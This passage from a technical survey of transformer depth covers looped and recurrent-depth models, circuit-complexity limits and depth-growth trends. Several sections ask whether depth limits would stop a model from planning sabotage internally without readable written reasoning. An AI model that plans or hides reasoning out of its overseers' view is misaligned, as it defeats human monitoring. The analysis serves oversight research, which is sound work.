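| Counting the edits between two strings | 90.7 | 76.5 | 94.8 |

Loops did better at equal step counts, but 64 written steps matched or beat eight loops on three of the four tasks. Comparing steps this way gives loops an advantage, because each loop recomputes the entire sequence while a written step processes only one new token. Xu and Sato argue that a loop and a written step take a similar amount of time, because writing one token at a time leaves much of the hardware idle. In their general proof, however, the looped model must grow with the size of the circuit, while the chain-of-thought model can stay small.

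In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), Saunshi and colleagues showed that a looped model can in theory simulate a chain of thought in which each token is determined by the ones before it. When a model samples its tokens, it can also use them as a source of randomness, for example to estimate how many solutions a puzzle has. A looped model has no such randomness between one token and the next. Xu and Sato prove that this gives chain of thought an advantage, assuming that some counting problems have fast randomized approximations but no fast deterministic ones. Many complexity theorists expect that every fast randomized method has a fast deterministic equivalent, so this advantage is less certain than the others.

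### How low a limit would have to be

After the press report about GPT-6 Astra, the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving objected to the idea that limiting depth would keep looped models safe. The blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes his argument. He had asked experts in circuit complexity, who so far agreed that limiting a circuit's depth achieves little unless the limit is very low. He considers the limit a "fake bound" if a model produces a token only occasionally, with a depth in the hundreds between tokens. The post's author assumes he means hundreds of layers rather than serial operations, since existing models already have a serial depth of more than 100 operations.

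The results on doubling support him. Every four extra layers double the input length that a model can handle. By the formula above, 100 layers are enough for any regular language on inputs of up to 8.4 million tokens, well beyond a context of a million, so depth is no longer a meaningful limit in principle for problems of this kind.

Other problems seem to need much more depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to planning in Markov decision processes, where each action leads to various situations with known probabilities and the planner looks for the choices with the best expected outcome. This problem is P-complete, so if circuits as shallow as those in NC could solve it, they could solve every problem in P. Merrill and Sabharwal list others, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit. Nobody knows a general way to combine the steps of these problems without first having the earlier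 results. If P is larger than NC, even a looped transformer whose loop count grows with a power of log n can't solve them on inputs of every size.

It is less clear how closely planning sabotage resembles these problems. When every action has a predictable result, planning means finding a route through a map of possible situations, and doubling works well for that as long as the model has room for the whole map. Real plans involve uncertainty, but the theorems are about exact answers in the hardest cases, while a model only needs a good enough plan for the case in front of it.

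These results also describe how the required depth grows with problem size, so they don't give a threshold. If P is larger than NC, large enough planning problems will exceed any depth that grows only with a power of log n. A problem with fifty possible situations may still fit into a hundred layers. Irving's objection is about whether a particular limit is low enough, and the theory of P-complete problems isn't enough to determine that. The theory does give some reason to expect that models will have to use text to work out sufficiently long plans. Researchers have to test models to find out whether a limit of 100 or 400 layers would prevent one from planning a given act without writing.

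### The conjectures after autumn 2026

Most of the results about what shallow models can't do depend on an unproved conjecture. The limit on tracking cups assumes that NC1 is larger than TC0, and the limit on planning assumes that P is larger than NC. The results about what depth makes possible, including doubling, don't depend on any such conjecture.

AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but the results don't seem to affect these assumptions. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which states that some problems require trying nearly every possible answer. Hundreds of studies rely on it, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, but none of the theorems above do. In November, the two companies proved that VP differs from VNP, as Root.cz's *OpenAI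 a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports. That result is about the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute certain polynomials, and it doesn't separate any of the classes used here. P versus NP was still open on December 3, according to the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), and it concerns problems that are probably harder than anything in P.

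A less prominent result, which Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed in an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication, comes closer. It is a new lower bound on circuit size. By their analysis, the proof shows that checking a list of n items for duplicates takes at least n(log n)ᵃ gates, for some positive constant a. The computer-checked part of OpenAI's work doesn't fully cover this bound, so specialists still have to confirm it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* explains that earlier bounds for general circuits on comparable problems had grown only in proportion to n. Showing that NC1 is larger than TC0 would require ruling out every shallow circuit of polynomial size, including those with n¹⁰⁰ gates, but the new bound would rule out only circuits slightly larger than the input. None of these results settles either conjecture.

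A problem can also turn out to need less depth than anyone had shown. In June 2026, five researchers proved that bipartite matching, which includes tasks like pairing workers with jobs they can do, is in NC, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*. Matching was never known to be P-complete, so the proof doesn't contradict the planning conjecture. But someone may still find a shallow method for a task that looks serial if it hasn't been proved P-complete.

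## Adding layers: how it deepens a model and why depth has grown slowly

Each new layer in a transformer adds a serial step and has its own weights, so it can do something that no other layer does. A standard layer has about 12 × width² weights, where width is the length of the model's vectors. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, which gives about 1.8 billion weights per layer and 174 billion across its 96 layers, close to the 175 billion that OpenAI reported.

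Doubling the number of layers doubles the weights, while doubling the width quadruples them. A developer with a fixed number of weights who doubles the layers must therefore cut the width by about 30%. By the NLS formula, doubling the width adds very little serial depth, only four steps per layer.

### What another layer costs

Layer 41 can't start processing a token until layer 40 has finished with it. More chips can speed up a wide layer by splitting its multiplications between them, but they can't run successive layers on the same token at the same time. If each layer took 50 microseconds, a 100-layer model would generate 200 tokens a second and a 200-layer model would generate 100.

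*DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the computation, memory and time needed by models of different depths, all with about 400 million parameters. The shallowest had 16 layers and a width of 1,216, and the deepest had 70 layers and a width of 640. To read a text of 4,096 tokens, the shallowest needed about 3.0 trillion operations and the deepest 4.4 trillion. The deepest model's key-value cache was more than twice as large. Computing time rose more steeply than the number of operations, because narrower layers use smaller multiplications, which leave more of the hardware idle.

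Deep models are also harder to train well. Each block adds its output to a running sum, which grows from layer to layer, so an addition of the same size changes the sum less at layer 70 than at layer 7. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) points out that upper layers could compensate with larger weights, but that most training methods penalize large weights.

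Even when training succeeds, each further layer helps less. A model's loss measures how well it predicts text, and is lower the more probability the model gives to the token that comes next. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) used about 200 data points from DeepMind's Chinchilla models to separate the loss due to limited depth from the loss due to limited width or data. The depth part fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Going from 50 to 100 layers would halve this part of the loss, and halving it again would take another 100 layers.

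Fahim and Karim (2026) go further in *The Depth Delusion*, arguing that beyond a certain depth, more layers make a model worse. At a width of 512, their 24-layer model had a higher loss than their 16-layer model despite having 25% more parameters. At around 7 billion parameters, 64 layers did worse than 32. But they used the same peak learning rate for every shape and trained each model only once. They also give two different sizes for the 64-layer model (6.38 and 7.08 billion parameters). *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) also tested a width of 512, with almost five times as much training text, and found that a standard transformer's gains from depth fell below their trend only between 64 and 128 layers. A threshold near 16 layers is therefore more likely to be a result of Fahim and Karim's training setup than a general property of transformers.

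### Layer counts since GPT-2

OpenAI doubled its layer count between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Since then, published counts for large models have mostly stayed between about 60 and 120.

| Model | Year | Layers | Width | Parameters active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 48 | 1,600 | 1.5 billion |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 96 | 12,288 | 175 billion |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 118 | 18,432 | 540 billion |
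| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 2024 | 80 | 8,192 | 70 billion |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 62 | 5,376 | 27 billion |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2026 | 61 | 7,168 | 32 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 93 | 7,168 | 104 billion |
| GPT-4 through GPT-6 Astra, Claude, Gemini | 2023–2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Fahim and Karim list the layer counts for GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 3. The counts for the two Kimi models come from ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6*, a vendor's analysis, and Kimi's model card for K3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, the same as K2.6. Every open model in the table from 2024 onward is shallower than GPT-3. Redwood Research observes that developers have instead added serial computation by letting models write longer chains of thought.

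The NLS formula gives GPT-3 a depth of about 8,100 with its context of 2,048 tokens. Redwood Research found a maximum of 17,000 among open models with a chain of thought, which is only about twice as deep, and the high scores of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro come partly from operations other than added layers. Redwood Research would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice the depth of the deepest open one. OpenAI has given only a relative figure for its own models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said their depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which the company has never published.

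### From parameters to 1.22 times a year

Redwood Research also compared the NLS depth of open models with their active parameters, the number of parameters used for each token. Depth was roughly proportional to active parameters raised to the power 0.26, so a model with ten times as many active parameters would be about 1.8 times as deep. Redwood Research combined this relationship with two other trends to get a yearly growth rate in depth.

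Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla study (2022) found that developers should increase both at the same rate. Compute then grows with the square of the parameters, which means that

parameters ∝ compute^(1/2)

With 0.26 rounded to 1/4,

depth ∝ parameters^(1/4) ∝ compute^(1/8)

Epoch AI's regularly updated *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. If depth grows as the eighth root of compute, it would increase by about 22% a year and double in about three and a half years.

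This calculation predicts more growth than open models have shown. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which should have made models 100 times larger and 3.2 times deeper. Scaling up GPT-3 by those factors would give 17.5 trillion active parameters and an NLS depth of about 25,500. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, fewer than GPT-3. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-3 was much larger than the Chinchilla rule recommends for its compute, and the companies with the most compute keep their designs secret. Still, the step from compute to parameters looks like the weakest of the calculation's three steps, because developers can also use compute to train on more text per parameter or to do reinforcement learning, and neither makes a model deeper.

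The growth of compute is better established. Epoch AI estimates that it grows four- to sixfold a year (90% confidence interval). Part of this growth has come from training runs, which have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects longer runs to stop being worthwhile once they last about nine months, which on current trends would happen around 2027. Compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers made up the difference, for example with more chips.

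The exponent of 0.26 describes how large and small open models differ, so using it to predict future models assumes they will follow the same curve. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) derives a higher exponent, 1/3, from a loss in which one part is proportional to 1/width and another to 1/depth. For a fixed number of parameters, which is proportional to width² × layers, the sum of the two parts is lowest when the width part is twice the depth part. This keeps the ratio of width to layers constant, so the number of layers grows with the cube root of the parameters. GPT-3 has roughly the predicted shape. Many developers keep the ratio fixed as they scale up, although *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) notes that earlier theory could not show that this makes the best use of compute.

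Fahim and Karim estimate that the best depth grows as compute^0.12, an exponent almost exactly equal to 1/8. The match is partly a coincidence, because they also estimate that the best width grows as compute^0.34. Together, these estimates imply that parameters grow as compute^0.80, much faster than the square root of compute. An older theory that Liu and colleagues cite predicts hardly any growth in depth, because each doubling of the width would justify only a fixed number of new layers.

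| Assumption | Depth grows as | Growth per year | Years to double | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's calculation | compute^(1/8) | 1.22× | 3.4 | 2.7× |
| Compute grows fourfold a year | compute^(1/8) | 1.19× | 4.0 | 2.4× |
| Compute grows sixfold a year | compute^(1/8) | 1.25× | 3.1 | 3.1× |
| Training runs stop getting longer | compute^(1/8) | 1.17× | 4.4 | 2.2× |
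| Width-to-layers ratio stays fixed | compute^(1/6) | 1.31× | 2.6 | 3.8× |
| Exponent doubles | compute^(1/4) | 1.50× | 1.7 | 7.5× |

The exponent would double if parameters grew in proportion to compute, or if depth grew with the square root of parameters. None of these studies found a value that high. Even with a doubled exponent, depth would take almost six years to grow tenfold.

### Do models use the layers they have?

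Csordás and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, by skipping one layer at a time while the model worked on grade-school math problems. Skipping a layer in the lower half changed what many later layers computed. Skipping one in the upper half affected the next token but had little effect on later layers and almost none on the tokens after it. The upper half therefore seems mainly to adjust the probabilities for the next token rather than to produce results that later computation uses.

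Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models use deeper layers for harder math problems or for questions with more hops, as would be expected if they solved problems one step per layer. They also looked for matching internal states in two Qwen2.5 models, one with 28 layers and the other with 48. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model seems to spread the same computation over more layers. These tests typically used only ten or twenty examples per condition.

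*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the work to Qwen2.5 models with up to 64 layers. It looked for the point where layers stop mostly erasing information from the running sum and start reinforcing it. On grade-school math, this happened at layer 20 of 28 in the smallest chat model and layer 46 of 64 in the largest, about three-quarters of the way up in both. Models trained to write long chains of thought didn't reach this point any later, which suggests that they reason better because they write more, not because they do more per token. The share depends on the method. By two other measures, the largest model's prediction didn't settle until more than nine-tenths of the way up.

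Curth, Lawrence and colleagues found more variation with a more controlled test in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026). They gave models short stories about family relationships that took two to ten hops to resolve and had single-token answers. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. The effect was clearer in models fine-tuned on the task, and strongest when the researchers did not try to preserve general language ability during fine-tuning. As with the add-on that Jin and colleagues trained, the models had depth that ordinary training had left unused, so studies of ordinary text can underestimate what the upper layers could do.

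Liu and colleagues propose an explanation for what those layers do. In a small open model, Pythia-410m, they found that 99.6% of tokens received small updates of similar size throughout the middle layers. Deeper Pythia models made smaller updates. The researchers conclude that the layers act as if each were making a rough estimate of the same quantity, with errors that partly cancel when the model adds the estimates up. This averaging would also explain why loss falls in inverse proportion to depth. A follow-up, *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026), looks to the attention mechanism to explain why the layers are so similar.

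### Designs that make deeper models worthwhile

Several recent designs change how layers pass on their results. Hyper-connections, the idea behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parallel running sums, let each layer read from and write to the sums in learned proportions. With attention residuals, each layer computes its own weighted mix of the outputs of all earlier layers, so later additions don't obscure an early result.

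Wang and colleagues compared ten designs with about 400 million parameters, adjusting the learning rate for each. Going from 16 to 32 layers raised the standard transformer's loss slightly, from 2.759 to 2.782. The loss fell from 2.729 to 2.699 with hyper-connections and from 2.751 to 2.718 with full attention residuals. Both designs kept improving up to 70 layers, the greatest depth tested. Their upper layers were also less interchangeable. When two layers in the upper three-quarters of a 32-layer model were swapped, the loss changed by more than 15% for 8% of pairs in the standard transformer, 35% with hyper-connections and 46% with full attention residuals.

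The versions closest to those in large open models did not keep this advantage. To save computing resources, Kimi K3 uses a form of attention residuals that groups layers into blocks and gives later layers only each block's total. In the tests, this form worked best at 20 layers. At 32 layers, the first eight contributed almost nothing, because each kept using the original input instead of earlier layers' results. DeepSeek's form of hyper-connections, which constrains how the running sums mix, worked best at 24 layers. Repeated mixing made the sums increasingly alike, so later layers had fewer distinct results to draw on.

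DeepSeek's constraints address the instability that unconstrained hyper-connections develop as models grow. One of Wang and colleagues' training runs with 500 million parameters failed, and at 1.6 billion parameters hyper-connections no longer improved clearly with depth, while full attention residuals still did. *Depth Memory* (2026) presents another design that improved with depth at 1.6 billion parameters, though at 400 million it did best with a moderate number of layers. In *Hierarchical Residuals*, a design with a wider running sum stayed close to its trend up to 128 layers. Developers can also adjust the training instead of the connections. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) cites CompleteP, a 2025 method that accounts for depth when setting up and training a model and can make deep models more efficient.

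The best depth may also depend on the training data. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found that models trained on math problems or images worked best with a width only about five times the number of layers, while the best ratio for language was at least ten times higher. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the two designs that benefited from depth did so most clearly on math and science text. Developers who train mainly for such tasks might therefore choose deeper models.

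Kimi K3 could be an early sign that depth is starting to grow faster. Kimi says it adopted attention residuals to improve information flow across the model's depth. K3 has the same width as K2.6 but about 50% more layers, an increase that would take about two years if depth grew 1.22 times a year. Active parameters rose from 32 to 104 billion, so depth grew as active parameters to the power 0.36, close to the one-third expected if the model's shape stayed fixed. But this is only one pair of models, and K3 still has three fewer layers than GPT-3.

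The new designs could plausibly raise depth growth from 1.22 to around 1.3 times a year, especially if full attention residuals work as well in models hundreds of times larger than those tested. So far, nothing in this research suggests that adding layers alone will suddenly break the trend. Better connections make each layer more useful, but each layer still adds to the time needed to process every token and needs its own weights. Looping removes the need for new weights, so a developer can double depth immediately by running an existing stack twice, while the same increase would take about three and a half years on Redwood Research's trend.

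## Looping shared layers a fixed number of times

A looped transformer gains depth by running the same layers more than once. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, sends each token through its 22 layers, then feeds the resulting vectors back into layer 1 for a second pass. As Raschka, who wrote *Build a Reasoning Model (From Scratch)*, explains, each token passes through 44 layers, though the model stores weights for only 22.

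### Entry, loop and exit

Many designs loop only the middle of the stack. A few entry layers run once and prepare the input, a shared block runs r times, and a few exit layers run once and turn the result into a prediction:

effective depth = entry layers + r × layers in the block + exit layers

In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) built a model with two entry layers, a block of four layers that runs four times, and two exit layers. Its effective depth is 2 + 4 × 4 + 2 = 20, but it has only eight distinct layers.

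At the start of every loop, this model also mixes the entry layers' output back in, so that the block still has access to the original input. Without this step, the model failed to train, ending with a loss of 7.40 instead of 2.79.

Looped models can also differ in the order they repeat layers. Most finish the whole block before starting again, so three layers run in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeat each layer before moving on to the next, in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, which gives the same effective depth. In a test on models with 6 billion parameters, their order did slightly worse at first but better after about 1.2 trillion tokens of training.

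### Fewer weights, the same work

Looping saves memory for weights but not computation, since running one layer eight times takes as many operations as running eight layers once. Schwethelm and colleagues calculated the costs of three models with the same width and a context of about 4,000 tokens:

| | 20 layers, no loops | 8 loops, same effective depth | 8 loops, same number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
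| Effective depth | 20 | 20 | 132 |
| Memory for weights (GB) | 2.55 | 0.98 | 2.57 |
| Operations per token (billions) | 3.13 | 3.28 | 20.00 |
| Key-value cache per text (GB) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.71 |
| Texts that fit on one 80 GB chip | 105 | 108 | 16 |

The cache doesn't shrink, because a layer receives different vectors in each loop and so computes different keys and values. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between both loops. This halved the cache's size, but the model performed worse, so they released the version with separate caches. Sharing a cache can also make serial depth grow with every token, which separate caches prevent.

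Looping can also reduce memory traffic. When a layer's repeats run consecutively, the hardware can reuse its weights soon after loading them. Gao and colleagues also needed less memory during training because their setup saved intermediate results once per stored layer rather than once per repeat. They used the freed memory to process larger batches, which kept the chips busier.

### What loops add when the weights stay the same

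The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which applied a single layer repeatedly. The number of repeats could be fixed, or the model could learn when to stop for each token.

Saunshi and colleagues at Google, in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, first tested looping on artificial tasks. A single layer could not add 32 three-digit numbers at all. The same layer looped 12 times got 99.6% of the sums right, nearly matching a model with 12 distinct layers. On a task that required following a chain of 32 hops through a sequence of letters, one layer looped six times was right 99.5% of the time. At one hop per loop it could have followed only six, so it probably learned a shortcut like the doubling method.

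They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens and measured perplexity, a version of the loss in which lower is better. A four-layer model had a perplexity of 10.12, and looping it six times reduced this to 8.79. A model with 24 distinct layers reached 7.40, so looping closed about half of the gap. When they looped four-layer models up to 12 times, accuracy on question answering and reasoning kept rising, but roughly with the logarithm of effective depth, so going from 6 loops to 12 helped about as much as going from 3 to 6.

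Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, ran the middle third of the layers eight times. At 1.3 billion parameters, this lowered perplexity from 11.95 to 11.42 and raised the score on a set of standard benchmarks from 25.4 to 28.4. Their looped model with 770 million parameters scored 25.1, almost as high as the ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters. But each token passed through about 3.3 times as many layers as in an ordinary model of the same size, so the smaller looped model needed more computation than the larger ordinary one.

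The same issue affects Ouro, a family of models from ByteDance that run through their layers four times. The larger version has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers, for an effective depth of 192, and it often matches much larger ordinary models. Gao and colleagues argue that it should be compared with a model of about 10.4 billion parameters, which would take about as much compute to train on the same text.

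Prairie and colleagues also asked how to divide a training budget between loops and text when the model's size is fixed. The best loop count grew as compute^0.40 and the best number of training tokens as compute^0.78, so a developer with ten times the compute should use about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as much text. For a model with 140 million parameters, the best loop count rose from 2 to 10 as compute grew 64-fold. This is useful advice for a model that has to fit on a phone, but the experiments don't cover the option of adding weights.

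### Loops compared with distinct layers

To measure how much a repeated layer contributes, Schwethelm and colleagues trained 116 models with an effective depth of 20 and one, two, four or eight loops. Models with more loops had fewer distinct layers, so every model of a given width did about the same computation per token. At equal training compute, the looped models always had a higher loss than the models with one loop, by 0.03 to 0.06 with two loops, 0.05 to 0.08 with four and 0.09 to 0.12 with eight. In a test with about 20 times as much compute, a model with four loops still had a loss 0.061 higher.

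The researchers describe the results with a formula for the number of parameters that an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss on the same text:

equivalent parameters = parameters used once + r^0.46 × parameters in the loop

An exponent of 1 would mean that repeated layers are as good as distinct ones, and an exponent of 0 would mean that repeating layers achieves nothing. At 0.46, four passes through a layer are equivalent to about 1.9 distinct layers. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops performs like an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

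This exponent is probably also the source of a figure that circulated after the report about GPT-6 Astra. The blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites an unnamed paper for the claim that running a block twice multiplies a model's effective parameters by 1.38. The formula also gives 2^0.46 ≈ 1.38. By the post's arithmetic, a looped model with 10 trillion parameters could perform like an ordinary one with 13.8 trillion.

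But the factor applies only to the parameters inside the loop. In the two-loop models of Schwethelm and colleagues, four layers run once and eight run twice, so the 12 distinct layers are equivalent to about 4 + 1.38 × 8 = 15 unlooped layers, a gain of 25%. Getting the full 38% would require looping every layer, which doubles the computation. For the same computation per token, a developer could run an ordinary model with 20 trillion parameters. The factor of 1.38 therefore measures how much a second loop adds to a given set of weights, not whether looping is better than adding weights when computation is the constraint.

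The exponent also depends on the design. It rose to 0.65 when the researchers carried two parallel running sums from loop to loop, a form of hyper-connections, and some models with two loops then matched or beat the ordinary ones. The ordinary models did not get the same improvement, though they might have benefited too. The exponent fell to 0.38 with a common training shortcut that sends correction signals back through only the last few loops. At these values, running the shared layers twice would be equivalent to giving them 1.30 to 1.57 times as many parameters. Giving each loop a few weights of its own can also help. *Tying the Loop* (2026) reports that this recovered most of the original performance when researchers converted existing models to looped ones.

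### Making up for the missing weights

For the same amount of computation, a looped dense model has fewer distinct weights than an unlooped one. A looped mixture-of-experts model can make up the difference by adding experts, which hardly changes the computation per token as long as each token still uses the same number of them. This may be why looping works better in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones.

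*SMELT*, a September 2026 study that Raschka summarizes, ran the middle half of the layers twice. Its researchers narrowed the vectors to offset the extra computation, then added experts to restore the total parameter count. They also kept the key-value cache about the same size. In models with up to 54 billion parameters, excluding the input and output vocabularies, they estimate that looping cut the training compute needed for a given loss by 6.8% to 18%. This saving is modest, but it is the best evidence that looping can help when compute and model size are held equal.

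Gao and colleagues used a looser standard for Loopie, a model with 20 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active for each token. They compared it with an ordinary model that had 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and took the same time to train. After about 600 billion tokens, Loopie overtook the larger model on the average of eight benchmarks, and it was still ahead at 800 billion. But Loopie did about 42% more computation in the same time because its batches were larger. The result shows a practical benefit for developers with similar hardware, but it doesn't show that a repeated layer is as good as a distinct one. Loopie's 27 layers run twice, for an effective depth of 54, only slightly more than the other model's 48.

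He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Looping Beyond Twice*, found that more loops could help even at nearly equal computation. They started with a ten-layer model that had 700 million parameters and used 26 of its 80 experts for each token. As they added loops, they used fewer experts per pass. Perplexity fell from 18.36 without loops to 17.37 with two and 16.54 with five, then rose slightly to 16.57 with six. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose only from 38.8% to 39.5%. Ten layers with 26 active experts is an unusual way to allocate computation, and the researchers did not test a model that used the same computation for more distinct layers. Their result may therefore be better evidence for the value of depth than for that of sharing weights.

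### More reasoning, little more knowledge

A model stores facts in its weights, and running the same weights again adds no storage. Raschka describes a 2025 study, *Beyond Parameters*, that tested memorization and reasoning separately. Looping barely changed how much information a model could store but improved its performance on multi-step math problems.

Saunshi and colleagues found a similar split in their language models. The table shows average scores in percent, except for perplexity. The puzzles are short versions of the pointer example, such as "a = 1, b = 2, c = a, d = b, what is d?"

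| Model | Perplexity | Recalling facts | Answering from a passage | Math word problems | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, run once | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, run once | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

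Both looped models did worse at recalling facts than the one with 24 distinct layers, but better on the puzzles. The 12-layer version, with half the layer weights, also did better on math problems. In another experiment, the researchers kept all 24 layers distinct but trained each group of four to resemble the next. Perplexity hardly changed, while the math score rose to 36.4 and the puzzle score to 57.2. Repeating similar steps may therefore help with reasoning even when it saves no weights. However, a weaker push toward similarity lowered the puzzle score to 42.5, so these scores may vary a lot between runs.

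Schwethelm and colleagues, who used many of the same tests, could confirm only part of this. At equal computation, looping hurt factual recall most clearly, while models with two or four loops did about as well as unlooped models when the answer was in a passage. On math problems and puzzles, the differences were no larger than those between repeated runs of the same model. Most of their models had far less training than those of Saunshi and colleagues, but a larger pair trained on 47 billion tokens showed no clear difference either. There is good evidence that loops add more to reasoning than to knowledge, but it is still unclear whether they improve reasoning more than distinct layers would for the same computation.

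### Why training breaks down

With many loops, small problems compound. Prairie and colleagues explain this with a simplified version of the loop that leaves out the attention and feed-forward blocks:

next state = A × current state + B × input

If A were the number 1.1, the state's existing contents would grow about 2.1-fold over eight loops and 21-fold over 32. If A were 0.9, they would gradually fade, and the input would keep the state from vanishing. In a real model, A is a table of learned numbers, and stability depends on how much repeated multiplication by A can stretch the state. In the runs that failed, training had pushed this factor to 1 or above. Parcae's design always keeps it below 1. Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates tested, while the plain looped model trained successfully only at the lowest.

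He and colleagues found two further problems in mixture-of-experts models. Over many loops, the layers' additions to the running sum can swamp the original signal. The model also tended to choose the same experts in every loop, so later loops repeated much of the same work. A plain 350-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 20.07 without loops and 23.75 with three loops. With six, training collapsed and perplexity rose above 1,300. To fix these problems, they shrank each layer's additions, mixed the input back in at every loop, and let each loop choose its own experts.

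Dense models appear to have a similar limit. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes an AI-written literature summary that covers a 2026 study by Fu and colleagues. In that study, plain looped models with 318 million parameters got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, while a stabilized version trained with up to 12 loops. According to the same summary, DeepLoop, another 2026 design meant to make training more stable, has been tested with no more than seven loops.

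More loops may not improve a model even when it is stable. The largest model of He and colleagues has 1.7 billion parameters and 15 layers. Without a limit on computation, its perplexity fell from 9.62 with no loops to 8.94 with three, 7.91 with six and 7.77 with nine, then rose to 7.84 with twelve. The exact gains are uncertain because of an inconsistency in how the training method was tested. These runs sent correction signals back through at most three loops at a time. In the 350-million-parameter model, the researchers compared this method with sending the signals through all loops. The two methods should be identical for a model with only three loops, yet the reported perplexities are 18.27 and 26.63, so some other difference between the runs must have affected the results.

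### Loops or more text

A developer who wants a model to do more serial computation can also let it write more. If a 40-layer model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, a version that runs the same layers twice per token could write 1,000 tokens with about the same computation. Both would run 80,000 layers in sequence, but the first would write a readable token every 40 layers and the second every 80.

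Written tokens have some practical advantages over looping. A model can write a lot about a hard problem and little about an easy one, while a fixed loop count applies to every token, including each word of the prompt. The text also stays available as working memory. Developers can train an existing model to write longer chains of thought, but Nanbeige's developers got better results from looping when they trained with it from the beginning. That requires more compute throughout pretraining.

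Loops don't fill up the context, and each one updates all the tokens in a prompt at once. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) builds on this by having a looped model repeatedly refine a fixed set of internal states instead of writing out each step.

So far, developers have mostly combined looping with written reasoning. Loopie and Ouro both have versions that write out their reasoning before they answer. There is little direct evidence on whether extra internal computation makes models write less. Raschka describes an August 2026 study of a billion-parameter model that fed each token's final vector into the next forward pass along with the token itself. The model wrote shorter solutions to math problems without losing accuracy, but the effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. This design carries information from token to token, so the result may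 not apply to fixed loops.

### Two loops in the largest models

The largest looped models with published designs use the fewest loops.

| Model or study | Largest size (parameters) | Loops | Effect on depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcae | 1.3 billion | 8 | About 3.3 times the stored layers |
| He and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 9 (best result) | 15 layers to 135 |
| Ouro | 2.6 billion | 4 | 48 layers to 192 |
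| Nanbeige4.2 | 3 billion | 2 | 22 layers to 44 |
| Loopie | 20 billion | 2 | 27 layers to 54 |
| SMELT | 54 billion | 2, middle half only | About 1.5 times the stored layers |

Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters and an average of 32 loops in training, is the main exception. Other large models may still be able to use many loops, because the teams behind them chose two mainly to limit the cost of training. Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop helped a little but slowed training and made it less stable. Gao and colleagues compared looping a small model N times with giving it N times as many layers, and looping fell further behind as N grew. They add that more loops could make sense where computation during use is cheap.

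As long as training cost determines how much developers loop their models, looping will probably add little hidden depth. Two loops can at most double a model's effective depth, and developers may give up some distinct layers, as Gao and colleagues did. But a developer willing to pay for the computation could go much further. Nine loops made the model of He and colleagues nine times as deep. That increase would take about 11 years at the 1.22-fold annual growth that Redwood Research estimates.

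That developer would have to choose the loop count before training. Ouro's developers reported no improvement from running more loops than they had trained with. Prairie and colleagues varied the loop count during training and still found that gains leveled off near the average count used in training.

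## Recurrent-depth models with an adjustable number of loops

A recurrent-depth model is trained with many different loop counts, so users can choose a count each time they run it. The best-known example is Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained on 800 billion tokens of text in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has 3.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but several later studies of recurrent depth use it as their test case.

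### Inside Huginn

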